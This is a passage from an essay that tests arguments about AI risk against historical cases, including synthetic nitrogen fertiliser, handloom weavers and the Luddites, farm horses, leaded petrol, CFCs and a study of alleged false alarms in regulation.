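The reaction turns four molecules of gas into two, so high pressure favours ammonia. Heat speeds the reaction up but also shifts it back towards nitrogen and hydrogen, so Haber needed a catalyst that would make it run fast enough without extreme heat. Carl Bosch, an engineer at the chemical company BASF, scaled up what is now called the Haber-Bosch process for industry. Modern plants pass the gases over iron at 400 °C to 500 °C and more than a hundred times atmospheric pressure, draw off the ammonia, and recycle the unused gas. Most of the energy goes into obtaining the hydrogen, usually from natural gas. Einarsson (2024), in *Nitrogen in the Food System*, puts ammonia production at 1–2% of the world's primary energy use.

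### How many people it feeds

The usual claim is that nitrogen fertiliser feeds about half of humanity. Its main source is *How a century of ammonia synthesis changed the world* (Erisman and colleagues, 2008), which estimated the share at 44% in 2000 and 48% in 2008. Nobody can observe the share directly, because it depends on how much food farmers would have grown without the fertiliser.

Three of their numbers are enough for a rough version of the calculation. A hectare of arable land supported 1.9 people in 1908 and 4.3 in 2008. They assumed that without the extra nitrogen, other improvements would have raised productivity by 20% between 1950 and 2000. If those improvements are applied to the 1908 figure, each hectare would support 1.9 × 1.2 = 2.28 people. That is 53% of the people it supported in 2008, so the other 47% depended on the fertiliser. The answer moves a good deal with the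 assumption:

| Assumed gain from other improvements | People per hectare without the fertiliser | Share who depend on it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 1.90 | 56% |
| 20% | 2.28 | 47% |
| 50% | 2.85 | 34% |
| 100% | 3.80 | 12% |

Better seeds and machinery might have achieved more than 20% if farmers had lacked cheap nitrogen and had to look for substitutes. But many of the new crop varieties raised yields largely because they could use heavy doses of fertiliser. Our World in Data's *How many people does synthetic fertilizer feed?* (2017) argues that older sources of nitrogen could not have replaced synthetic fertiliser. Legumes yielded less than half as much as cereals in the late nineteenth century, and manure recycles nitrogen without adding any. This makes the bottom row of the table hard to believe, but a figure of a third is not absurd.

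The newest estimate, Our World in Data's *World population fed by synthetic nitrogen fertilizers* (2026), relies on an older figure. It takes Erisman's 48%, holds it constant after 2008 and multiplies it by each year's population, giving about 3.9 billion people in 2023. The best independent check is a study of 2019 data by Paolo Gabrielli and Lorenzo Rosa, which they summarised in Rural 21's *Producing nitrogen fertiliser with net-zero CO₂ emissions*. They traced the nitrogen from factory to plate, country by country, and concluded that it fed 3.8 billion people.

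Gabrielli and Rosa's global averages give a similar answer. Farmers applied 107 million tonnes of synthetic nitrogen in 2019, and about 20% of it, or 21.4 million tonnes, reached people as food. The median person eats 84 grams of protein a day, which is about 16% nitrogen. That is 13.4 grams of nitrogen a day, or 4.9 kilograms a year. Dividing 21.4 million tonnes by 4.9 kilograms gives 4.4 billion people. Gabrielli and Rosa got a lower number because they used separate figures for each country.

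The two methods agree, which is reassuring, but they measure different things. Gabrielli and Rosa counted the people whose protein matches the nitrogen farmers now apply, not the number who would starve without it. A healthy diet needs only about 50 grams of protein a day, and at that level the same 21.4 million tonnes would be enough for 7.3 billion people. Livestock eat about three-quarters of the nitrogen in the world's crops, so people depend on fertiliser in large part for meat and milk.

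### Explosives from the same plants

Ammonia is also the starting point for most explosives. Chemists oxidise it to nitric acid and use the acid to make ammonium nitrate, nitroglycerine and TNT. According to Erisman and colleagues, Haber wanted his process to supply explosives as well as food. When the Allies cut Germany off from Chilean saltpetre in the First World War, Haber-Bosch plants supplied the German army, and Erisman's team think this may have prevented a quick Allied victory. They link the process to 100 to 150 million deaths in twentieth-century armed conflicts.

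That figure is best read as an upper limit. It must include a large share of the deaths in the century's wars, and armies had killed on a vast scale before Haber and would have found other ways to kill without him. Even if the figure is right, the process has fed far more people than it has killed. Erisman and colleagues nonetheless write that it "remains questionable" how far the consequences were beneficial, and their reasons include pollution as well as war. Fertiliser that washes off fields feeds algal blooms in coastal waters, and some of the rest turns into nitrous oxide, a greenhouse gas that also damages the ozone layer.

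The timing of the benefits matters for the cost-of-delay premise. Explosives were among the first large uses of the process. Most of the food came after 1960, and the use of synthetic nitrogen has risen about tenfold since then. If Haber had succeeded ten years later, few people would have gone hungry in those ten years, and the First World War might have ended sooner. This is a guess, and a late start might also have held back the harvests of the 1960s. But the benefits *b* in the formula for delay vary from year to year, so dividing an invention's total good by the number of years will overstate the harm from an early delay.

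### Dependence that comes after adoption

The number of people who depend on a tool is the present population minus the population that could live without it. When people first adopt a tool, that number is usually zero, since everyone alive has managed without it. It can be higher if an older supply is failing, or if the population is about to outgrow it, as Crookes believed. Erisman's estimates of the share of people who depend on nitrogen fertiliser start at 0% in 1900 and rise as farmers use more of it and more people live on the crops. Dependence on farming grew in the same way, as the world population rose from what is usually estimated as a few million foragers to more than eight billion people, far more than hunting and gathering could feed.

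Four billion people need fertiliser now, but this does not show that anyone needed it in 1908. Our World in Data says that without the Haber-Bosch process, billions of people "would have died prematurely, or never been born at all". Fertiliser met a need if it kept people from dying, but if those people would otherwise never have been born, it allowed the population to grow, much as kayaks did for the Polar Inuit. Some philosophers count additional happy lives as a benefit as real as lives saved, so they would consider Haber's invention an enormous good in either case. But if it only allowed the population to grow, people could have done without it, whereas the dependence premise claims that they needed it to survive.

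Because of Crookes's forecast, the fertiliser example does not rest only on reasoning backwards. The population was already growing quickly, and people in richer countries were already eating more wheat. Without synthetic nitrogen, people would probably have ploughed up more forest and grassland, eaten less meat, had smaller families in some places and starved in others, though nobody can say in what proportions. Still, some of the need existed before the tool, so fertiliser is stronger evidence for the dependence premise than farming is.

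The 2026 war on Iran has tested how heavily people now depend on nitrogen fertiliser. About a third of seaborne fertiliser used to pass through the Strait of Hormuz, according to NPR's *How a fertilizer shortage caused by the Iran war* (2026), and the strait's closure also held up natural gas for fertiliser plants elsewhere. The World Bank's *Fertilizer prices surge as Strait of Hormuz disruptions tighten supplies* reported that the price of urea, the most common nitrogen fertiliser, had risen to its highest level since 2022. At the end of October, Rahman's *Middle East fertiliser exports decline by 70% as Iran war disrupts supplies* (2026) reported that analysts were warning of smaller harvests and higher food prices.

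There is good evidence of the disruption, but not yet of hunger. NPR reported that large rises in American grocery prices were unlikely, and in September the International Food Policy Research Institute's *How are fertilizer markets coping* (2026) described "a mixed picture" for prices and supplies. Any effect on crops would also appear only months after farmers had gone without fertiliser. Gabrielli and Rosa estimate that 1.78 billion people eat food grown with imported fertiliser or with fertiliser made from imported gas. In 1900, closing a strait in the Persian Gulf would not have changed how much nitrogen reached their great-grandparents' fields.

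People could in principle give up synthetic nitrogen, but not quickly. Einarsson concludes that farmers could very likely feed ten billion people without it, and without more farmland, if the average diet contained less meat. If diets stayed as they are, he expects that giving it up would almost certainly lead to food shortages, faster deforestation or both. Governments have agreed to cut the nitrogen that farming loses to the environment by about half by 2030, but Einarsson finds that most are moving much too slowly to meet that target.

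People could come to need AI in the same way. If hospitals, power grids and food distributors reorganise their work around AI systems and stop training people to work without them, millions of lives will depend on those systems. That would be a strong reason not to switch them off suddenly, but it would not be evidence that people needed AI in 2026. A dangerous fault discovered at that stage would also be much harder to deal with than the same fault discovered early.

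## Textile machines and horses: who gains when work is mechanised

The Industrial Revolution is the case people cite most often for the track-record premise. Machines took over work that people in Britain had done by hand, and some of those people rioted, but their great-grandchildren were far richer than they had been. Most workers gained little for several decades, though, and the records of the cotton trade show who lost in the meantime.

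### Spinners and weavers

The two main steps in making cotton cloth are spinning raw cotton into yarn and weaving the yarn into cloth. Inventors mechanised spinning first. In *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, the economists Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) report that spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of work in the early 1700s. Samuel Crompton's mule, which spun many threads at once, cut this to 2,000 hours in 1780, and power-assisted mules cut it to 300 by about 1795.

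Cheap yarn increased demand for weavers, who still worked on handlooms at home. Their pay rose, and many former spinners became weavers. Between 1780 and 1800 a weaver could reportedly earn 40 shillings for a four-day week. Riots against spinning machines stopped after 1779, because the growing trade soon employed the people the machines had displaced. Many economists of the day concluded that new machinery would be just as painless in every other trade. This was an early version of the argument from technological history, and weaving itself soon became a counterexample.

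Britain had about 2,400 power looms in 1813, 14,150 in 1820 and at least 100,000 by 1833. By the mid-1820s a boy minding two power looms could produce up to fifteen times as much as a weaver at home. Handloom weavers earned 240 pence a week in 1806, twice what cotton factory workers earned. By 1820 they earned 99 pence, less than the factory workers, and by 1830 only 75. A parliamentary committee calculated in 1835 that a weaver's weekly earnings would have bought about 281 pounds of food around 1800 but only 103 around 1820. The committee was responding to petitions from weavers, who had reason to exaggerate, but witnesses with no sympathy for them described the same decline.

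Acemoglu and Johnson attribute the fall in handloom weavers' pay after 1806 mainly to the power loom, but most of that fall came before 1820, when there was still only one power loom for every seventeen handloom weavers. Weaving was easy to learn, and the number of handloom weavers had more than doubled since 1788, so they were also competing with one another, in a trade that war had disrupted. The power loom probably did more to prevent a recovery than to start the decline. Few weavers could escape the decline by changing jobs. Some hated the discipline of the factories, but there were also only 11,000 factory weaving jobs in 1820, and factory owners often preferred to hire women and children.

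### What the Luddites wanted

The Luddites were textile workers who broke machines between 1811 and 1817. Their name now means anyone hostile to technology, which Binfield (2004), in *Writings of the Luddites*, considers a mistake. The first Luddites were framework knitters in Nottinghamshire, who made stockings on hand-operated frames. They accepted frames in general but objected to wide frames that produced shoddy material for cut-and-sewn stockings, and to employers who hired people without the seven-year apprenticeship the law required.

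Marxists Internet Archive's *The Luddites and the Combination Acts* reprints a declaration of 1 January 1812 in which the knitters threatened to destroy frames that made "spurious articles" and any frame whose owner did not pay the agreed prices. A Nottingham magistrate, whose letter appears in The National Archives' *Why did the Luddites protest?*, likewise thought the main motive was resentment of employers who underpaid. The historian Eric Hobsbawm called machine-breaking "collective bargaining by riot". By 1812, legal routes had failed, as Parliament had banned trade unions in 1799 and rejected a minimum wage for weavers in 1808.

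The popular picture of the Luddites is still partly right. In January 1812 a band smashed five frames at the house of a knitter, George Ball, even though his workers certified that he paid the full price. In Yorkshire the most active Luddites were croppers, who trimmed woollen cloth with shears weighing forty or fifty pounds and wanted to get rid of the machine that threatened their work. The movement faded after the government sent troops and spies, trade reopened, food became cheaper and some employers raised wages. The authorities executed 17 men in 1813.

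In March 1812, someone using the name "An Old Weaver" defended machinery in a Manchester handbill with an argument still used today. The writer said that machinery had quadrupled the number of spinners and weavers and that cheaper yarn meant more weaving, and asked what right a few people had to complain when everyone else benefited. The people who did not benefit included more than 200,000 handloom weavers, whose pay was already falling.

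The Luddites' main complaint was that employers were using machines and untrained labour to push down their pay, and for the weavers this is broadly what happened over the next twenty years. Lists of false alarms about technology often include the Luddites. Machines did not cause permanent mass unemployment, but the knitters had not predicted that in their declaration.

### How long wages took to rise

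Other workers might have gained enough to make up for the weavers' losses. In *Engels' pause*, the economic historian Robert Allen (2009) compared output per worker in Britain with average *real wages*, meaning pay adjusted for the cost of living. He found that between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46% and real wages by only 12%. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%. Allen named the first period after Friedrich Engels, who described the poverty of English workers in 1845, just as that period was ending.

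Other historians dispute the figures. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, recalculated the rise in output per worker from Allen's own sources and got 39%. He also pointed out that the 12% comes from an older cost-of-living index, and that Allen's own index gives 18%. Published estimates of the rise in real wages over those sixty years vary widely:

| Estimate | Rise in real wages, 1780–1840 |
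| --- | --- |
| Older index, as quoted by Allen | 12% |
| Allen's own index | 18% |
| Humphries and Weisdorf | 35% |
| Clark | 46.5% |

If Gregory Clark's figure is right, wages kept up with output over the sixty years as a whole. Even so, they grew only about 0.6% a year, and his series shows little or no rise until well into the 1810s. Much of his disagreement with Allen is about the price of bread. Clark inferred it from the price of wheat because he thought the quality of loaves had changed. Allen used recorded prices for a loaf whose quality the law fixed, which seems the better method. Handloom weavers' pay collapsed on either index.

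Crafts has a more serious objection to the claim that factory owners took the gains. Dividing workers' pay by the price of what they bought, which was largely food, shows whether they lived better. Whether they received a smaller share of what the country produced depends on a different calculation, which divides their pay by the price of everything the country produced, including cotton cloth, which was getting much cheaper. Crafts finds that workers' share of national income rose slightly, from about 56% in 1800 to 60% in 1860. Profits grew mainly at the expense of landowners' rents. He thinks wages rose slowly because output per worker also rose slowly.

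He also notes that Britain's population was growing by more than 1% a year, which he estimates would have cut real wages by about a quarter in earlier centuries. So even a small rise in wages may have been an achievement, and without the new machines many workers might have been poorer still. This is the best defence of the track-record premise in the period when it looks weakest. But wage figures leave out much of life in the new industrial towns, such as the parts of Manchester where 7,095 people shared 33 privies.

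Wages rose substantially in the second half of the century, but explanations differ. In Allen's model, the new machines first raised the demand for capital, which raised profits. Owners invested those profits, and once there was enough capital for the new technology, wages rose along with output. Acemoglu and Johnson put more weight on the kind of technology and on politics. They point out that an employer's demand for labour depends on what one *more* worker would add, not on average output per worker. A mill that replaces a hundred weavers with ten machine-minders produces far more per worker, but its owner may have no use for an eleventh machine-minder. They argue that wages rose when railways and heavy industry created tasks that only people could do, in repair, design and clerical work, and when workers gained unions and the right to vote, which fewer than one man in ten had before 1832.

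Allen's model reproduces the timing without unions or votes, but he calibrated it to the same period, so the fit does not rule out a role for politics. If Allen is right, slowing investment in AI could make a pause in wage growth last longer. If Acemoglu and Johnson are right, faster investment won't be enough to raise wages unless the new systems leave people with work to do and some power to bargain over pay. Workers could lose that power if employers no longer needed them.

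### New jobs and old ones

Supporters of rapid AI development often make claims about jobs as well as wages. The entrepreneur Messer (2026) writes in *The death of humanity* that every earlier technological revolution "generated more employment than it destroyed, on a lag". His examples include the car industry, which came to employ more Americans than the horse economy had. A stronger version is that technology creates new kinds of job at least as fast as it destroys old ones. But the number of kinds of job is a poor measure of total employment, since a new occupation may employ fifty people while a lost one employed 240,000.

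The cotton industry is a fair test of the lag, because the figures that Acemoglu and Johnson reprint cover both the machines' workers and the people they replaced. Employment, in thousands, was:

| Year | Factory workers | Handloom weavers | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1788 | 60 | 108 | 168 |
| 1806 | 90 | 184 | 274 |
| 1820 | 126 | 240 | 366 |
| 1831 | 187 | 240 | 427 |
| 1847 | 277 | 53 | 330 |
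| 1862 | 452 | 3 | 455 |

From 1788 to 1862 the industry's workforce nearly tripled, as Messer's claim predicts. But between 1831 and 1847 the number of handloom weavers fell by 187,000, while the factories added only 90,000 workers. The industry's total workforce did not pass its 1831 level again until after 1856, when a weaver who was forty in 1831 would have been at least sixty-five. This comparison somewhat overstates the harm done by the machines, because 1847 was a bad year for trade, and railways and other industries were hiring. Acemoglu and Johnson find no mass unemployment in the country as a whole, but the stronger claim fails in the industry people usually have in mind.

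A slower spread of power looms might have spared some weavers, because older ones could have retired and fewer young people would have entered a dying trade. But cloth would have stayed more expensive for everyone else. Paying the weavers compensation, or the minimum wage they had asked for in 1808, might have protected them at less cost than delay. Their case therefore supports sharing the gains of a technology at least as strongly as it supports slowing the technology down.

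The economist David Ricardo, who saw some of this happen, told Parliament in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. Two years later he added a chapter to his main book saying he had changed his mind, and wrote in a letter that if machines could do all the work people did, nobody would need to hire people. No machine of his time came close to doing that, but later machines could do nearly all the work that horses did.

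### Working horses

For most of the nineteenth century, new machines made horses more useful. Railways carried goods between towns, and horses hauled them to and from the stations. Judging by that record, someone in 1900 would have expected the next engine to make horses more useful too. But the number of horses on American farms peaked at 21.4 million at the start of 1915, according to Utah Digital Newspapers' *Less Horses*.

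*The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959) reports almost 26 million horses and mules on farms in 1920 and fewer than 3.4 million in 1958. About 3 million were left by 1960, according to Cowboy Way's *Horse and Mule Population In The USA*. Meanwhile, the number of tractors rose from 246,000 in 1920 to nearly 4.7 million in 1954, according to census figures reported by Southeast AgNet (2026). A 1943 study in the South found that using a tractor instead of mules cut the operating cost of some jobs by up to half.

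Horses could still do useful farm work after mechanisation. In 1956 about a third of American farms used them for at least a day, mostly to pull light equipment on small plots. But most of those farms used them for fewer than ten days that year and had to feed them all year. Nearly half of the horses and mules that left farms that year were slaughtered, mostly for dog and cat food.

Messer's example of the car industry and the decline of the horse describe the same transition. People gained jobs from it because they could build, drive and repair the new machines, and horses could not. In the early 1980s Wassily Leontief, another economist, compared workers with horses to warn that people might one day be in the horses' position. Unlike horses, people can own property and vote, and no owner decides how many of them are born. They could own shares in the machines or tax those who do, and then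 live well without wages. That would depend on who owned the machines and who made the laws, since the labour market would not bring it about by itself.

### What sets the ceiling on pay

Suppose a machine does the work of four people equally well and costs 2 dollars an hour to run, including its purchase price spread over its life. An employer who can get as many machines as he wants will hire four people instead only if their combined pay is no more than 2 dollars an hour, so pay for that task cannot stay above 50 cents an hour per person. If the machine's cost falls to 1 dollar an hour, the ceiling falls to 25 cents. People can still earn more while machines are scarce or employers are slow to buy them. They can also move to a task the machine can't do, where this ceiling does not apply.

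Economists have a well-known reply, also due to Ricardo, for the case where machines can do everything better. The principle of *comparative advantage* is that people can still gain by specialising in whatever they are *least* bad at. Suppose a machine and a person can do the following in an hour:

| | Reports written | Boxes packed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Machine | 20 | 10 |
| Person | 1 | 5 |

In an hour, a person can pack 5 boxes or write 1 report. A machine can pack 5 boxes or write 10 reports in half that time, so it is better at both tasks. But if the person packs the boxes, the machine can spend that half hour writing 10 reports. If machines are scarce, an hour of the person's time is then worth up to 10 reports to the employer rather than 1, or up to 30 dollars if reports sell for 3 dollars each. Better machines can therefore raise the pay of people who are worse than them at every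 task.

This argument depends on the machines being scarce. If anyone can run another one for 2 dollars an hour, an employer can replace the person's hour of packing with half a machine-hour, which costs 1 dollar. The person still has a comparative advantage in packing boxes, since writing reports would pay at most 10 cents an hour, but that does not guarantee enough to live on. Ten hours of packing would earn 10 dollars, which is too little if food and shelter cost 15 dollars a day. Farm horses had a comparative advantage too, in planting small plots, but by the 1950s that work rarely paid for their feed.

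Cheap machines might also make food and housing cheaper, so that 10 dollars would be enough. That is a reasonable hope for goods whose main cost is labour, but less so for land and energy, which the machines would also need and their owners would also want. The benign result economists usually expect therefore requires either a limit on the number of machines or valuable tasks that they can't do. Past machines left many such tasks, and defenders of the similarity premise have to argue that AI will too.

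### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best recent evidence on AI and employment comes from payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed a fixed group of American firms, which together had 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees, from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five equal groups by how much of the work a language model could do, and compared employment across the groups for workers of different ages.

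They found no general loss of jobs. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, total employment at these firms rose by about 6%, and in the most exposed fifth of occupations it rose by about 4%. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and rose by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed jobs is therefore 19% below where it would have been with the same 10% growth (89 rather than 110, from a starting level of 100). The gap was 15% in July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap.

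Some details point to AI as a cause. The losses are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, while employment is flat or rising where people use it mainly as an aid. The pattern remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out technology firms and computing jobs, and the gap has kept widening long after interest rates peaked. But they do not claim to have measured the effect of AI. Exposed and unexposed occupations were already diverging in some ways before ChatGPT. The gap shrinks when they compare occupations with similar levels of education, and it is larger in their data than in national surveys. Their sample also has too many large firms to represent the whole economy.

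Messer cites a March 2026 study by two Anthropic economists, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, who found no detectable rise in unemployment among the workers most exposed to AI. Both findings can be true because the gap among young workers comes from firms hiring fewer of them, not from layoffs. Someone who fails to get a job in software may take one elsewhere or stay in education.

An occupation can also be in trouble before total employment falls. The number of handloom weavers was still rising in 1820, after their pay had more than halved. In the payroll data, hiring has slowed but base pay has not yet adjusted. The number of power looms took seven years to rise from 2,400 to 14,150, and factories later took decades to reorganise around electricity. Three and a half years of stable total employment could therefore mean that the technology will destroy few jobs or that it has only begun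 to spread.

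## Leaded petrol, CFCs and the record of warnings

A technology's harms can take as long to appear in statistics as its effects on jobs. The American engineer Thomas Midgley developed leaded petrol and the gases known as CFCs, both of which turned out to be dangerous. Doctors warned about leaded petrol in the 1920s, but companies went on selling it for almost a century. Chemists warned about CFCs in 1974, and governments agreed to restrict them thirteen years later. In both cases, a sensible person could at some point have counted the warning as a false alarm.

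### Leaded petrol

In 1921 Midgley, of General Motors, found that a little tetraethyl lead stopped engines from knocking, which happens when some of the fuel in a cylinder explodes too early. Engines could then compress the fuel more and get more power from it. Leaded petrol went on sale in Dayton, Ohio, in February 1923. Physicians had long known that lead was poisonous, and a scientist at the US Public Health Service had already called the additive a serious menace to public health. In October 1924 five workers at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey became delirious and died after breathing its fumes.

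Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, worried more about the public than about the workers. In 1925 he predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly every car would run on leaded petrol before the public or the government noticed. The manufacturer suspended sales while a committee of experts examined 252 men, mostly drivers and garage workers. In January 1926 the committee reported that it saw no good grounds for a ban. It added that wider use over many years might do harm that a seven-month study could not detect, and asked for further research at public expense. The government did not pay for any. Sales resumed, and for the next forty years industry-funded scientists did most of the research.

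Henderson was right. Lead damages children's brains at doses that cause no obvious illness, and by the 1960s cars were spreading it wherever people lived. The United States began to cut the lead in petrol in the 1970s, partly because it ruined the catalytic converters that new cars needed. Between 1976 and 1980, the amount of lead in American petrol fell by about half, and the average lead level in Americans' blood fell by 37%.

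McFarland, Hauer and Reuben estimated in 2022 that childhood lead exposure had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of 824 million points, an average of 2.6 points each and nearly 6 for people born in the late 1960s. The figure is approximate because they inferred exposure before 1976 from petrol sales, and some of the lead in children's blood came from paint and pipes. The UN Environment Programme credits the worldwide phase-out with preventing more than 1.2 million early deaths a year, though that figure is a rougher extrapolation. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in July 2021, but many small aircraft still burn leaded fuel.

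Jens Reimer knew at once when his kayak rudder failed, and he had lost little. Leaded petrol lowered the IQ of millions of children by a few points each, which no parent could have noticed, so people could not learn from the failure until someone measured it. Anyone who checked Henderson's warning in 1950 would have found that an official committee had cleared the product and that there had been no visible epidemic in 25 years of heavy use.

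### CFCs and the ozone layer

Midgley's other invention made homes safer. Refrigerators in the 1920s used gases such as ammonia, sulphur dioxide and methyl chloride, and leaks sometimes killed people. Midgley and his colleagues replaced these gases with *chlorofluorocarbons*, or CFCs, compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine that are neither flammable nor poisonous. Companies later used them in spray cans and foams. CFCs had an excellent safety record among their users for more than forty years.

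In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that the stability of CFCs was what made them dangerous. Because almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down, they drift up into the stratosphere, where strong ultraviolet light splits off chlorine atoms. Each chlorine atom (Cl) then attacks ozone (O₃), the gas that shields the ground from most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light:

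Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the second reaction unchanged and can start again. It may destroy 100,000 ozone molecules before it gets locked up in another compound.

Manufacturers correctly objected that nobody had observed any such ozone loss. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, but the forecasts became milder as chemists refined their models. In 1979, the US National Research Council expected an eventual ozone loss of more than 16%, but in 1984 it expected only 2–4%. A list of exaggerated scares written in 1984 could reasonably have included this one. The next year, the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over its Halley Bay station had fallen by about 40% since the 1960s.

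Molina and Rowland were right that CFCs destroy ozone, but nobody had predicted this ozone hole, which was the worst of the damage. Chemists worked out that in the polar winter, reactions on the surface of icy clouds turn harmless chlorine compounds into chlorine gas. The first spring sunlight then splits the gas into atoms that destroy ozone all at once. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, agreeing to halve the use of CFCs, and within five years strengthened it to a near-complete ban in rich countries from 1996. DuPont, the largest manufacturer, had opposed controls for years but came to support them as it developed substitutes.

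To estimate what the treaty achieved, atmospheric scientists simulate the "world avoided", in which nobody restricted CFCs. Paul Newman of NASA and colleagues (2009) assumed that production would grow by 3% a year. Their simulated world had lost 17% of its 1980 ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065. Summer sun in a city such as Washington would then burn fair skin in about five minutes. CFCs are also powerful greenhouse gases. In a 2021 simulation that included ultraviolet damage to plants, Paul Young and colleagues found about 2.5 °C of extra warming by 2100.

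The numbers for 2065 probably exaggerate what the treaty prevented, because they are based on the assumption that people would have kept making more CFCs for decades even as they sunburned more easily. Without the 1987 treaty, countries would more likely have agreed to one later. Simulations of the recent past depend less on the assumption of continued growth, and one from 2015 found that without the treaty the Antarctic ozone hole would have been 40% larger by 2013. The ozone layer is now slowly recovering. According to the UN-backed scientific assessment published in January 2023, ozone should return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic, if countries keep to the treaty.

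### Warnings that people acted on

Most people never noticed any effect of ozone loss on their own lives, so someone who remembers the alarm of the 1980s could conclude that it was false. Any warning that leads people to prevent the harm can be mistaken for a false alarm in this way, which makes false alarms seem more common than they are.

The better a society responds to warnings, the more of them will look like false alarms afterwards. Suppose people issue 100 warnings, 40 of which concern real dangers, and they act in time on 25 of those and ignore the other 15. A historian who counts only disasters will find 15 and conclude that the other 85 warnings were false alarms, when only 60 were. If people had acted in time on all 40, every warning would have looked false.

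Anyone whose prediction failed can claim that the warning prevented the harm. One way to check is to see whether the supposed cause of the harm went away. With ozone it did. CFC production collapsed, the chlorine in the stratosphere peaked in the 1990s, and ozone stopped declining. The biologist Paul Ehrlich fails this check. In *The Population Bomb* (1968) he wrote that India could not possibly feed 200 million more people by 1980. India's population later doubled, and the amount of food per person rose. Ehrlich cannot take credit for the better harvests either, because India had begun importing high-yield wheat seed before his book appeared. He also endorsed a plan to end food aid to India as a hopeless case, which could have caused the famine he predicted.

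Ehrlich maintained that he had been right, and said in 2015 that he would now use even more apocalyptic language. The engineer Dan Luu writes in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record* that he had expected Ehrlich to argue that his warnings had averted the crisis.

Other cases are harder to judge. Before 2000, companies and governments spent several hundred billion dollars repairing software that could not handle dates after 1999, and few systems failed. Countries that spent much less also had few failures, which suggests that some of the work was unnecessary. But those countries also used software that foreign companies had already repaired. Predictions of nuclear war are hard to judge for a different reason: if one had come true, few people would be left to record it.

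### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

The most systematic attempt to count false alarms is *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). The study tested a common objection to the precautionary principle, the idea that regulators should act on a suspected danger before they have proof. Critics say this leads governments to regulate risks that don't exist. The European Environment Agency had asked industry representatives for examples around 2001 and received none that it considered suitable.

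The team searched the literature for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", interviewed experts and collected 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm. It counted a case as a *regulatory false positive* only if regulators had acted to reduce a suspected risk and later evidence showed, with at least "high confidence" (67% or more), that the activity did not pose that risk. For each case the team looked first for reviews by international scientific bodies, then for national reviews, and then for individual studies.

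Only four cases met both conditions. A 2013 update by Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, lists the verdict on each of the 88, which add up as follows:

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence is still uncertain | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Nobody regulated it | 11 | Coffee and pancreatic cancer |
| Critics considered only some of the harms | 7 | Hair dyes |
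| Reducing the risk would create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False positive | 4 | Saccharin |

Ozone depletion is one of the 28 real risks that had been called false alarms. A 1994 book listed it as a false alarm while the ozone hole was still opening every year, so successful prevention can't explain the mistake.

In two of the four false positives, regulators slowed a technology down. The United States required warning labels on saccharin in 1977 because it caused bladder cancer in rats, through a mechanism that turned out not to matter in humans. Regulators also held back food irradiation, which kills germs, after early animal studies suggested it was harmful. In the other two, precaution meant doing something new in a hurry. American farmers planted extra maize in 1971 against a crop disease that came back much weaker than expected. In 1976 the US government set out to vaccinate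 the whole country against a swine flu that never spread. It stopped the programme after 40 million people had been vaccinated and doctors had reported 107 cases of a rare nerve disease, six of them fatal.

The small number of false positives depends heavily on the definition. A warning that led to no regulation cannot count, which excludes the false claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism, even though it led British parents to refuse the vaccine. It should count here, because the false-alarm premise concerns warnings of every kind. If all 11 unregulated alarms were false, the total would be 15 of 88, or 17%. If the 32 uncertain cases also proved harmless, it would be 47, or 53%. That is too high, because some of the unregulated products did real harm, including the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that caused serious infections. But at least one uncertain case now looks more like a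 false alarm, since a 2024 review for the World Health Organization found no link between mobile phones and brain cancer. Hansen and Tickner admit that other researchers might sort some cases differently. Most food regulators, for instance, would reject their verdict that the flavouring monosodium glutamate is a real risk.

The 88 cases are a sample of accusations that a warning was false, most of them from a few books by critics of regulation, so even a perfect classification would not give the base rate of false alarms. Warnings that everybody now accepts, such as Henderson's, are missing from the list, and so are the many that people forgot. All the cases concern health or the environment, so they are weak evidence about warnings that a technology will destroy jobs or escape control. Hansen and Tickner conclude that false positives are rare compared with dangers that regulators missed,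 but they did not sample the missed dangers either. The study does give good reason to distrust lists of false alarms, because at least 28 of the 88 alleged false alarms were real risks.

### The comparison with coffee

According to the essayist algon33, the AI researcher Yann LeCun once compared fears about AI to old fears about coffee. In 2024 the psychiatrist Scott Alexander complained on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that people who argue this way find one thing people worried about that turned out fine and conclude that AI will be fine too.

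Alexander looked for a better argument behind the coffee example. It may remind readers of many other panics that came to nothing, but they can just as easily remember dangers that people ignored until too late, such as tobacco, leaded petrol and the painkiller OxyContin. To know which memories to trust, readers would need to know how often warnings proved wrong and how often people missed real dangers, and Alexander doubts that anyone has counted this or could. Each example might also be a small piece of evidence. That would work if someone had picked it at random, but the people who bring up coffee went looking for a warning that proved wrong.

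Simple arithmetic supports him. Suppose that either 50% or 95% of past warnings were false, and nobody knows which. Someone looking for a false warning will find one in either case, so the coffee story can't help decide between the two figures. A randomly chosen warning that proved false would favour the higher figure, but only by 95 to 50, or about two to one. Alexander admits that his own side makes the same mistake. The computer scientist Stuart Russell likes to point out that Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of atomic energy less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. That story shows only that experts can be wrong about what is impossible, which everyone already knew.

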